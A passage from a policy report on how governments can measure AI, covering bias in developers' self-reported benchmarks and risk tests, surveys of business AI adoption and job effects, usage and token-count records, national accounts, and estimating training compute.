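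Percentages of use raise the same problem, apart from the sampling limits of usage records. Wan and colleagues consider Anthropic a leader here because it has analysed a million conversations and the economic tasks people use its models for. Such analyses show each task's share of use. If programming fell from 40% to 30% of conversations while the number of conversations tripled, the amount of programming would have more than doubled. An official who knew only the percentages might think that programmers were losing interest.

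### Launches and share sales

A company chooses when to release a model and its scores. Outsiders usually get the model at the same time and may need weeks to test it. By then customers have signed contracts and the press has turned to other stories, so a correction reaches fewer people than the original claim. Companies can also time a release to respond to a rival's. Singh and colleagues list cases in which leading developers overtook each other on Chatbot Arena within days. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Google model on 21 November. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that Google was testing several versions at once, since no company develops a new model in a week. The evidence is anecdotal, as they acknowledge, but the sequence shows that a government can learn little from a single day's ranking.

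Selling shares strengthens the same incentive. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, notes that large AI companies need new investment because revenue is not keeping up with spending. A company about to sell shares to the public has a reason to announce good results before the sale and delay bad ones until after it.

Yet the sale also forces the company to disclose information. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, presents the prospectus as the first real look at the company's finances, which outsiders had previously known mainly through voluntary announcements and leaks. Investors can sue if a prospectus omits a serious risk, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus. They include AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing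 Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Fear of lawsuits may keep a company from publishing risk tests and then make it warn investors about every conceivable danger. Neither practice helps officials learn how often a model actually acts on its own.

### Researchers who depend on the company

Relying on outside researchers may not free officials from this bias, because testing a frontier model requires money and access, and the developer can supply both.

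FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with more than 60 mathematicians. When OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, it advertised a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with an earlier best of 2.0%, The Decoder reported. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned this, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that drew attention to the funding.

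Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still completing that set when it wrote the account. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. It asked for permission before presenting the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known about the sponsor. Epoch AI said its contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically.

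No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI staff denied using them to guide its development. But a reader in December 2024 could not have judged the risk of either. A government analyst who saw the November paper would have assumed that no developer had paid for or seen FrontierMath, and would have given o3's score too much weight.

Researchers can depend on companies in ways that are much less visible than a contract. Five of the 13 developers in the transparency index say that they give outside researchers free use of their models. Some projects would be impossible without it. However, a researcher who hopes for more free use has a reason to choose a topic less critical of the company, even if the company never asks for this. Evaluators accredited and paid by a public body would feel less of this pressure.

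### Companies that judge their own risks

Many developers set risk thresholds, which are levels of danger at which they promise to add safeguards or withhold a model. Wan and colleagues found that 7 of the 13 developers publish theirs, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI do not. A company with a threshold usually writes it, designs and runs the test, interprets the result, and earns money if it concludes that the model can go on sale.

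Commercial interest can affect how a company interprets an inconclusive result. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards if its model doubles a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. It recruits 100 beginners and gives half of them the model. Ten of the 50 without the model succeed (20%), as do 18 of the 50 with it (36%). Doubling would have required 40%, so the company reports that the model stayed below the threshold. But with groups this small, the 16-point gain has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The result is compatible with no help at all, and also with a gain of 33 points, far beyond the threshold. Given this data, a cautious company would say that it could not rule out danger and add the safeguards, while a company about to launch its model may say that it found no proof of danger.

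Companies sometimes report findings that go against their commercial interest. According to Wan and colleagues, several have said they could release a model only after safeguards had reduced biological risks to an acceptable level. But the companies themselves decided that the safeguards were good enough, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish tests of how well their safeguards work.

### How large the effect is in medicine

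Nobody has measured the total effect of commercial interest on AI data. The best measurements from other fields are in medicine, because thousands of comparable trials state who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane review, a type of systematic survey that follows strict published methods. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials (Sismondo, 2021, *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*).

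Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). The two groups did not differ clearly on harmful side effects.

The standard checks for poor method did not explain the difference between sponsored trials and others. Sponsored trials did about as well on most of those checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was receiving which treatment. Sismondo describes other sources of the bias. Companies choose the comparison drug, the dose, the patients, the length of the trial and the measure of success. Their contractors run most of the trials, and company writers often draft articles published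 under academics' names. Trials with good results are also more likely to reach a journal.

Sismondo concludes that industry funding causes the bias. But companies may pay for large trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success, in which case some of the 1.27 reflects better drugs. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than in independent studies, by a ratio of 0.83. Better drugs explain this less well, because they would improve both the results and the conclusions. However, only six papers examined this agreement, and the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98.

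More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those funded by industry and other sources. These figures cover only highly cited trials, and successful trials attract more citations, so both percentages are probably higher than for trials in general.

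Applying the 1.27 figure to AI would be wrong. Drug companies submit trials to a regulator before a medicine goes on sale, whereas much of what AI developers publish is closer to marketing, which might make the bias larger. On the other hand, anyone can buy access to a released model and repeat a simple test in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a drug trial. In both fields, an official can check the quality of each published study carefully and still miss the bias in the whole collection.

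### What speaks for company data

Some facts are available only from the companies. Wan and colleagues stress that outsiders find it very hard to estimate what a model cost to build. IBM said one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, and the developer Writer said its models cost $7–8 million. Without those statements, a researcher would have had to guess from hardware prices and rumours. A company's staff also know which experiments failed and which odd results turned out to be software faults.

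Commercial interest can also increase disclosure. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Consumers rarely ask where a model's training data came from, but a bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on part of the risk, so it may want to know, and a supplier that can answer has an advantage.

A company caught lying loses customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators. This risk gives some protection against false numbers, especially ones that outsiders can check by using the model, but much less against omissions. Outsiders may expose a false benchmark score within a week of release, but they have nothing to check when a company never publishes a study. Officials therefore have more reason to trust a specific, testable statement than the general impression that a company's publications give.

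### Telling bias from honest limits

A missing figure is not in itself evidence of bias. IBM and Writer say they lack data on how intensively their business customers use their models, because the customers hold it. A developer may also have too few staff to repeat every test, or may discover a problem only after publication. Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish these cases from self-interest.

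The most useful record for detecting selective publication is a complete list of the tests a company began, with dates. Researchers in medicine used a similar record when they compared the antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to regulators with those in medical journals. They found that trials with positive results were much more likely to have reached a journal. In AI, an official could compare a developer's internal test log with its publications. Lack of time would be a plausible explanation for the gaps if the developer left out good and bad results equally often, but not if it left out mostly bad ones.

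Fresh questions can expose selection and memorised answers if there are enough of them. On FrontierMath, one could compare a model's score on the 250 problems for which OpenAI has the solutions with its score on the 50 for which OpenAI does not. If the two sets were equally hard and the model's true rate on both were 25%, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 13 points in 19 cases out of 20. The comparison might well miss a gain of several points from having seen the answers, so a small gap would be only weak evidence that the model had not benefited from them.

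IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index and xAI scored 14, so the technology itself does not make disclosure impossible. The comparison is imperfect because IBM's models are much smaller and rivals would learn less from their details. Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it. They may be protecting real competitive secrets or avoiding scrutiny. An official could tell which by asking for the same figure in confidence, because companies could then no longer cite secrecy towards competitors as a reason to refuse.

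Changes over time can also help to reveal bias. If a company stops publishing a figure that it collected without difficulty the year before, it probably didn't stop because the figure is hard to measure. Bias is more likely if the change follows bad results, a lawsuit or plans to sell shares, and less likely if the company dropped flattering and unflattering figures together.

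## How well can governments count AI use and its effects on jobs?

Governments can survey the firms and households that use AI instead of relying on figures from AI companies, and government statisticians have no commercial interest in the results. But existing estimates vary widely. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review by Goldschlag that the American think tank Economic Innovation Group published in June 2026, lists estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 that range from 9% to 78%.

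### The official surveys of firms

The Annual Business Survey gives the most detail on American firms. The Census Bureau sends it to between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses, depending on the year, and they are legally required to respond. In the 2018 and 2019 surveys, 3 to 6% of firms reported using AI, and in the 2023 survey about 6% did. The Bureau doesn't ask about AI every year, and results take about two years to appear. It released the 2023 survey's results in autumn 2024, but they covered 2020 to 2022, so the newest data available that autumn ended weeks after ChatGPT launched.

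BTOS, the Bureau's fortnightly survey, is much faster, with results published within weeks. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million employers into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel each fortnight, so each firm's turn comes every twelve weeks. The panel closes on a Sunday night, and the Bureau discards late answers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. The survey is voluntary, however, and only about 10 to 15% of firms respond. The resulting 20,000 to 30,000 answers are enough for a national figure but often too few for a local one. The Bureau withholds about 28% of the figures in the state tables to avoid revealing confidential information.

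Neither survey measures how much firms spend on AI. The Bureau planned to add a question about this spending to the 2025 wave of a third survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but in mid-2026 the newest data from that survey were for 2023.

The British government surveys businesses about AI by telephone. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, then held longer conversations with 50 of them. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, and was 45% among property firms. Sampling error on the 32% is about 1.5 percentage points either way, or a little more after weighting, so chance cannot explain the doubling. The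 results came out in October, six months after the last interview.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, includes AI in a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees. It found that 13.5% of them used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The survey leaves out the smallest firms, which make up most businesses, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the American or British ones.

### Three versions of one question

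The Bureau has changed the BTOS question on AI twice. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) compares the three versions. The results in the table come from that piece, Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a continuously updated copy of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Asked from | Use in the last two weeks that counts | Share of firms answering yes |
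|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% at first, about 10% by September 2025 |
| 17 November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% at first, 24.6% in the fortnight to 4 October 2026 |
| 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% in the fortnight to 1 November 2026 |

The first change raised the figure from 10% to 17% within about two months. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no under the old wording, because it did not use the chatbot to make furniture, but had to answer yes under the new wording. The figure rose most among large firms, which have whole departments for personnel and marketing. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026.

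The old wording had already misled people. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo charted the same data and described AI adoption at large companies as "trending down" in the chart's title, because the figure had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. By October 2026 it was 40.7% on the broader question. The summer dip may have been real, but the old question measured a narrower kind of use than most readers of the chart would have assumed.

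The second change followed an order Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Three weeks later the Bureau was asking firms about "SI-powered data analysis". The new name is easy to misunderstand because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot for emails might therefore say no when asked whether the business uses superintelligence.

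Any effect of the new question looks small so far. If the figure had kept growing as it did between July and early October, it would have reached about 25.2% and then 25.7%, but the Bureau recorded 24.2% and 25.0%. Random differences between panels can easily amount to half a point, so two fortnights of data are too few to show whether the new question changed the results. The Bureau could test this by sending the old question to a random half of one panel and the new question to the other half.

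### Firms, workers and payments

Surveys that use the same words can still produce different results if they count different things. Many American figures count each firm equally, whether it employs three people or 30,000. An employment-weighted figure weights each firm by its number of employees. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and don't use AI, while a tenth has 110 employees and does. Ten per cent of the firms use AI, but 55% of the employees (110 of 200) work for a firm that does.

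In the 2018 Annual Business Survey, fewer than 6% of firms regularly used AI, but the figure was 18% when weighted by employment, as Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson note in Brookings' *Counting AI*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure was about three times the unweighted one in 2018 but less than twice it in 2025–26, which suggests that AI has spread from large firms to smaller ones, although the two surveys asked different questions. Both weighted figures include everyone employed by a firm that uses AI anywhere, so they don't measure the share of workers who use AI themselves.

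Measuring workers' use of AI requires surveying workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares BTOS with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which academics ask a few thousand people about AI. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms said they used AI, while 41% of individuals said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for work. Weighting firms by employment closes part of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from employees who use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge, because the person who fills in the firm's form can't report use they don't know about.

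Estimates also depend on who answers the survey and what counts as AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firm used AI. The American share was 78%, the top of Goldschlag's range. Executives may know more about their firm's technology than a junior employee who receives a government form, though researchers disagree about that. The survey also covered many technologies, including robots and self-driving vehicles, and only 54% of the American firms used language models to generate text. Executives who used AI themselves did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

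Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, measures AI use from payments instead of questionnaires. Its index counts a customer as an AI user if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the September 2026 figure as 55.9%, from a sample of more than 85,000 businesses. A payment shows that a firm bought something, but payment data miss free chatbots and include subscriptions that nobody uses. More importantly, Ramp's customers are firms that chose a modern expenses app, so they may not be typical of all businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) introduces payment data by stating that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. BTOS, which samples all employers, found that fewer than a quarter used it that month.

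| Population | What counts as use | Date | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employers | Any business function, last two weeks | October 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| US employers, weighted by staff | Any business function | Winter 2025–26 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| UK businesses | Use of AI | Early 2026 | 32% | Ingham |
| US individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
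| Ramp's US customers | Payment for an AI product | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Any of a list of AI technologies | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

An official deciding whether small firms need help to adopt AI should use the first figure, because it gives small firms their full weight. The survey of individuals is more useful for setting workplace rules on chatbots, because many of the people affected work for firms that don't consider themselves AI users. All of these counts miss some use, because people don't always know that their accounting or scheduling software contains AI.

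### Firms that don't answer

A response rate of 10 to 15% distorts a survey's results only if the firms that answer differ from those that don't, but the error can then be large. Suppose 15% of firms use AI, and 20% of those firms answer the survey, compared with 10% of other firms. In a panel of 200,000 firms, 6,000 of the 30,000 users and 17,000 of the 170,000 non-users would answer. AI users would then make up 26% of responses (6,000 ÷ 23,000).

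The overall response rate in this example is 11.5%, well within the usual range for BTOS, so nothing would look wrong. With 23,000 answers, sampling error is only about 0.6 points either way, so the agency would report a range of roughly 25.5 to 26.7% when the true figure is 15%. A larger sample would narrow that range without bringing it closer to 15%.

If *u* is the true share of users and *k* is their response rate divided by that of other firms, then

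reported share = *ku* ÷ (*ku* + 1 − *u*)

If true use (*u*) is 15%, the reported figure is 21% when *k* is 1.5 and 8% when *k* is ½. The bias also distorts trends. If *k* stays at 2 while true use rises from 15% to 20%, the reported figure rises from 26% to 33%, an increase of seven percentage points instead of five.

Nobody knows the value of *k* for BTOS. It may be close to 1, because AI is only one subject in a general survey of business conditions, and firms don't decide whether to answer because of that subject. But the Bureau collects answers through an online form, and a firm whose staff like online tools may be more likely both to fill it in and to use AI. Statisticians usually correct for non-response by giving more weight to the kinds of firms that answer least, such as small builders. This works only if small builders who use AI answer as often as those who don't.

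A better check is to follow up with a random sample of the firms that didn't respond, by telephone if necessary. In the example, 24,000 of the 177,000 nonrespondents use AI, or 13.6%, compared with 26% of respondents. If an agency persuaded 1,000 of these nonrespondents to answer, it could detect the difference and combine the results from both groups to estimate the true rate of 15%.

### What the surveys find about jobs

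Counting lost jobs is harder than counting users, because someone has to decide what caused each loss. BTOS puts the question to firms directly, asking how AI affected their total employment over the last six months. Tabarrok compares the two rounds in which the Bureau has asked it:

| Reported effect of AI on employment | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
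| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These answers are good evidence that most firms had not yet seen AI change their staffing, but weaker evidence about its effect on the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one person and two others each cut 500, equal shares of firms report increases and decreases, but the net loss is 998 jobs. A firm that bought software instead of hiring ten graduates may also answer "no change", since its headcount has not changed.

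*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which Goldschlag summarises, reports that 44% of firms using AI said it helped workers with their tasks, 10% said it replaced tasks and 11% said it created new ones. Of those that replaced tasks, 71% said the number was small. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. For the next three years, the executives predicted that AI would cut employment by an average of 0.7%, which would be 700,000 jobs in an economy with 100 million. Employees at such firms expected a rise of 0.5%.

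The other way to look for an effect is to track workers. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate America's unemployment rate, covers more than 65,000 households. It has no questions about AI, so researchers take people's occupations from the survey and add an "exposure" score, an estimate of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. They check whether workers in more exposed occupations are doing worse than others. Some studies have found little difference, and others have found fewer jobs and shorter hours in the more exposed occupations. If AI were transforming the labour market as a whole, one would expect a change in how workers are spread across occupations, but a team at Yale's Budget Lab found no significant change.

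The survey is too small to detect a shock confined to a narrow group of workers. Suppose a month's sample includes 100 programmers aged 22 to 25, of whom 10 are unemployed. The margin of error on that 10% is about 6 percentage points either way, so a rise to 14% could be sampling error.

### Payroll records and the youngest workers

Payroll companies have much larger samples. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. They compared occupations within the same firm to allow for shocks that hit the whole firm, such as a lost contract. The 16% is the fall relative to the less exposed group, not the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment of young workers in less exposed occupations had grown from 100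 to 105, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen from 100 to about 88.

The main dispute is over timing. Two studies using other private data, one on job advertisements and one on career profiles, found that jobs exposed to AI began to decline before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI cannot have caused that part of the fall. Lambert and Schindler found that working from home, which is common in the same occupations, predicted the fall in junior hiring more reliably than AI did. One possible reason is that beginners are harder to train remotely. Another study does support a role for AI, finding that firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work later hired fewer juniors.

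These results make it likely that young people in exposed occupations have had a bad few years, but they don't show how much of that is due to AI. More payroll data of the same kind won't settle this, because exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, and the payroll files don't show whether a particular employer uses it. ADP's customers are also not a random sample of employers, and ADP could stop sharing its data at any time.

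### Usage records from AI companies

AI companies have better data than any survey on what people do with their products. Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in 2025, sorts Claude conversations by the occupational task they resemble. The first edition used millions of conversations and found that software development and writing made up about half of all use. In 36% of occupations, at least a quarter of the tasks on a standard list appeared in the conversations. This figure does not measure how much of the work AI was doing.

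OpenAI's equivalent, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), drew on messages from consumer accounts. Tom Cunningham co-wrote it before the dispute over OpenAI's economic research. The paper found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Goldschlag's summary mistakenly reports that the share of work messages grew. At work, people used ChatGPT most for writing. Microsoft's researchers studied conversations with the company's Copilot assistant and found it most successful at gathering, processing and communicating information.

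Surveys could hardly reproduce this detail, since few people remember exactly what they asked a chatbot days earlier. But each company sees only its own customers, and people choose different products for different tasks. Suppose Claude handles a fifth of all AI conversations and a rival handles the rest. Half of Claude's conversations and a tenth of the rival's are about programming. Programming then accounts for 18% of all conversations, but a study of Claude alone would give a figure of 50%.

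The records also leave out whole groups of users. OpenAI's study excluded business accounts, the ones a labour ministry would most like to know about. A conversation doesn't show who is typing, either. A question about ending a lease may come from a lawyer, a landlord or a tenant, and if a classifier labels it as legal work, the results will overstate how much lawyers use AI. Officials can use such records to learn which tasks people try to hand over to AI, but they need a sample of the whole population to find out how common this is.

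### Pooling the token counts

If one provider's records are unrepresentative, a government could combine records from all providers. Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose a Generative AI Intensity Index for the United States. Providers already count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because many customers pay by the token. Under the proposal, each provider would convert its text, images and other output into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent. The provider would then use customers' industry codes and locations to report totals by industry and region.

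Officials would get a frequent measure of how intensively each industry uses AI. BTOS can't provide this because it counts a firm that sends one request a fortnight the same as one that sends a million. If AI use surged in legal services, a region might prepare retraining for paralegals. A surge in one city might alert its electricity supplier to higher demand.

To protect privacy, providers would remove personal identifiers and add up the figures before sending them, so the government would never receive an individual firm's records. NIST would write technical standards for counting and reporting, and the statistical agencies would apply the confidentiality rules that already protect Census data. Businesses would not have to fill in any new forms.

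The drawback of this protection is that an agency that receives only totals cannot check them. It would depend on each company's metering, customer list and decisions about which industry each customer belongs to. Even an honest company would find it difficult to classify its customers. Goldschlag doubts that AI companies have the information to do so, because official industry codes describe a single place of business and a provider may know only the head office that pays the bill. Many requests also arrive through another company's software. If a thousand dentists use an appointments app built on GPT, OpenAI's records show one customer in the software industry.

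Tokens are also an imperfect unit of work. Suppose a region's lawyers use AI to review 1,000 contracts in a year, at 20,000 tokens each, or 20 million in total. The next year they review 800, but with a newer model that reasons at length and uses 100,000 tokens per contract. The index would rise fourfold, to 80 million, although the lawyers did a fifth less work. Normalisation might correct for this if somebody revised the conversion rates with every new model, much as statisticians revise the basket of goods in a price index. The index would also miss the use of open-weight models that firms run themselves.

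Goldschlag would rather have AI companies share customer information with the statistical agencies, under the legal protections that already cover such data. The Census Bureau would match the customers to its own register of businesses, as it already does with firms that hold patents. It would then know each customer's industry, size and payroll, and could see which kinds of firms were missing from the data. This seems better for a government worried about commercial bias, because the Bureau would have to take much less on trust from the companies, though they would have to trust it with their customers' names.

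### Gaps in the national accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP) can leave out some of what firms invest in AI, as Makridis and Brynjolfsson explain. Suppose an insurer pays a consultancy $10 million to clean its data and redesign its work around AI. Accountants usually treat this as an ordinary running cost, so the insurer's $10 million of expenses cancels out the consultancy's $10 million of output, and GDP does not change. If they treated it as investment, like a new building, GDP would be $10 million higher. The usual treatment makes firms look unproductive while they are building up their AI systems, and then unexpectedly productive later. A study of American manufacturers found this pattern, with productivity falling after firms adopted AI and rising afterwards.

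A second gap is that the accounts can miss improvements in quality. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its product without raising the price, the accounts show growth only if statisticians treat the improvement as a fall in price. This adjustment can be much larger than the change in spending. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that quality-adjusted "AI GDP" grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025. Growth of 2,500% is a 26-fold increase, so if spending had doubled, the price of a given amount of AI output would have had to fall by about 92% in a year. Such growth does not imply a similar rise in tax revenue.

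GDP leaves out almost all free use of AI. Someone who plans a holiday or drafts a complaint with a free chatbot saves time, but nobody pays, so the benefit isn't counted. Some countries publish separate accounts of unpaid household work, which they value by the hours people spend on it. The economist Diane Coyle points out that this method fails when a machine does the work, because the measured value falls with the hours even though the family is no worse off. Makridis and Brynjolfsson want statisticians to look for uncounted harms as well, such as new openings for hackers and the losses of writers whose work companies used to train AI.

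The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, has started with the narrower question of how much the production of AI adds to the economy. Three of its economists note that most research covers the use of AI and that little is known about its production (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026). The bureau's director promised experimental statistics for 2026 on the size of the American AI economy, from building data centres to developing algorithms (Arora, 2026). They would show how much of the country's growth comes from building AI, which a minister could otherwise mistake for the benefits of using it.

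### Linking the records governments already have

Most of Goldschlag's eleven recommendations would use data that American agencies already hold. The most valuable one would link firms' answers about AI use in BTOS and the Annual Business Survey to state unemployment insurance records, which show whom nearly every employer hires, loses and pays. The Census Bureau, which has both, could then compare employment at similar firms with and without AI, before and after adoption. The comparison would rely on each firm's reported AI use instead of an exposure score.

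The insurance records don't contain occupations, so they cannot yet show whether a firm is losing accountants or drivers. Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from income tax forms, where people list them, or having states collect them from employers, as Washington state has begun to do. The resulting figures would appear about nine months late. A national register of new hires could speed them up, because employers must report each hire within 20 days.

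Goldschlag also wants AI questions in the Annual Business Survey every year, an AI supplement to the Current Population Survey, and new questions for firms in the monthly survey of job openings, which might cover how many hires and layoffs AI had caused. Goldschlag expects firms' answers about those hires and layoffs to get worse with time, because a firm that has used AI for five years and reorganised around it can no longer say what its staffing would have been without it. The remaining proposals include a common method for AI companies' usage statistics, a count of new AI businesses, better data on graduates' careers and more money for researchers who work with confidential records.

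In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the main statistical agencies to study AI's effects on work and called for an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate the effort. Two bills in Congress would do the same. A hub could keep the agencies from duplicating one another's work, but it will add little unless it is allowed to combine their records.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI. Mandatory reporting would solve the problem of non-response, but the figures would still depend on managers giving the true reason for each layoff. Employers can more reliably report how many people they employ in each occupation and whether they use AI, leaving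 statisticians to work out the connection. Requiring AI providers to report would have a similar advantage, because they would be reporting quantities they already meter. A voluntary token index would miss any provider that did not take part.

### The condition of the statistical agencies

All of this depends on agencies being able to do the work, and fewer people answer their surveys than used to. The response rate of the US Current Population Survey fell from about 90% in the early 2010s to below 70% in 2025. The response rate of Britain's Labour Force Survey fell to about 17% in 2023, so low that the Office for National Statistics stopped publishing the survey's estimates for a time. Lower response increases the risk of the kind of bias that turned 15% into 26%, and it shrinks the already small samples of young programmers or paralegals.

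Money is a second constraint, because following up with firms that don't respond, matching records and testing new questions all take skilled staff. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 contributed to a gap in the BTOS series just as the Bureau was changing its question. By October 2026, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* listed 38 datasets that federal agencies had ended since January 2025, including a report on oil storage capacity last published nearly two years before its official cancellation.

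Governments can also have a stake in the answer. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak job figures. A future head who has to announce that AI is raising unemployment will remember this. Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* that administration officials proposed in September 2026 that the census stop asking about race and leave out millions of residents. This could also affect labour statistics, because the Current Population Survey uses census-based population totals to scale its sample up to national figures. The order on "super intelligence" changed the wording of a survey within three weeks, whereas the British department tested its questions on respondents and ran a pilot before its main fieldwork. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies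 to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term. If that definition differs from what firms understand by AI, the Bureau may have to change its question again.

The agencies start from a stronger position than they did during the internet boom. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin judges them to be in "much better shape than in 1999" because they have mature databases that follow businesses and their employees over time. Jarmin was the Census Bureau's deputy director in 2019 and so is not a neutral judge, but the databases exist, and they are the same ones Goldschlag wants to link. If a government protected these databases and paid to link them, it could learn more about AI and jobs than any AI company can, because AI companies don't know what happens to workers after they lose their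 jobs.

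## Can a government track computing power for itself?

Surveys can reach the many firms that use AI, but they are little help with the few that train frontier models. However, training takes a lot of physical equipment, which officials can look for without a developer's permission.

Computing power, or "compute", is easier to track than data or ideas. Only a few firms, such as Nvidia, Google and Huawei, design AI chips that are produced in large numbers, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. The chips are housed in very large data centers, whose electricity use is metered. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. OpenAI reported using about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. It published no figure for GPT-4 in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, almost 70 times as much.

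### From chips to operations

The estimate is a multiplication:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from one another, and long runs break down and restart. Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

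Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. It trains a model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

An outsider has to estimate most of these terms. If the chip count could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, utilisation is between 30 and 50%, and the run lasted 60 to 120 days, the total could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 7.3 × 10²⁶ operations. An official could conclude that the run had passed 10²⁶, but not which of two similar rivals had used more. The number format adds to the uncertainty, because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit.

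There is a second method, which doesn't involve chips at all. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct itself, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

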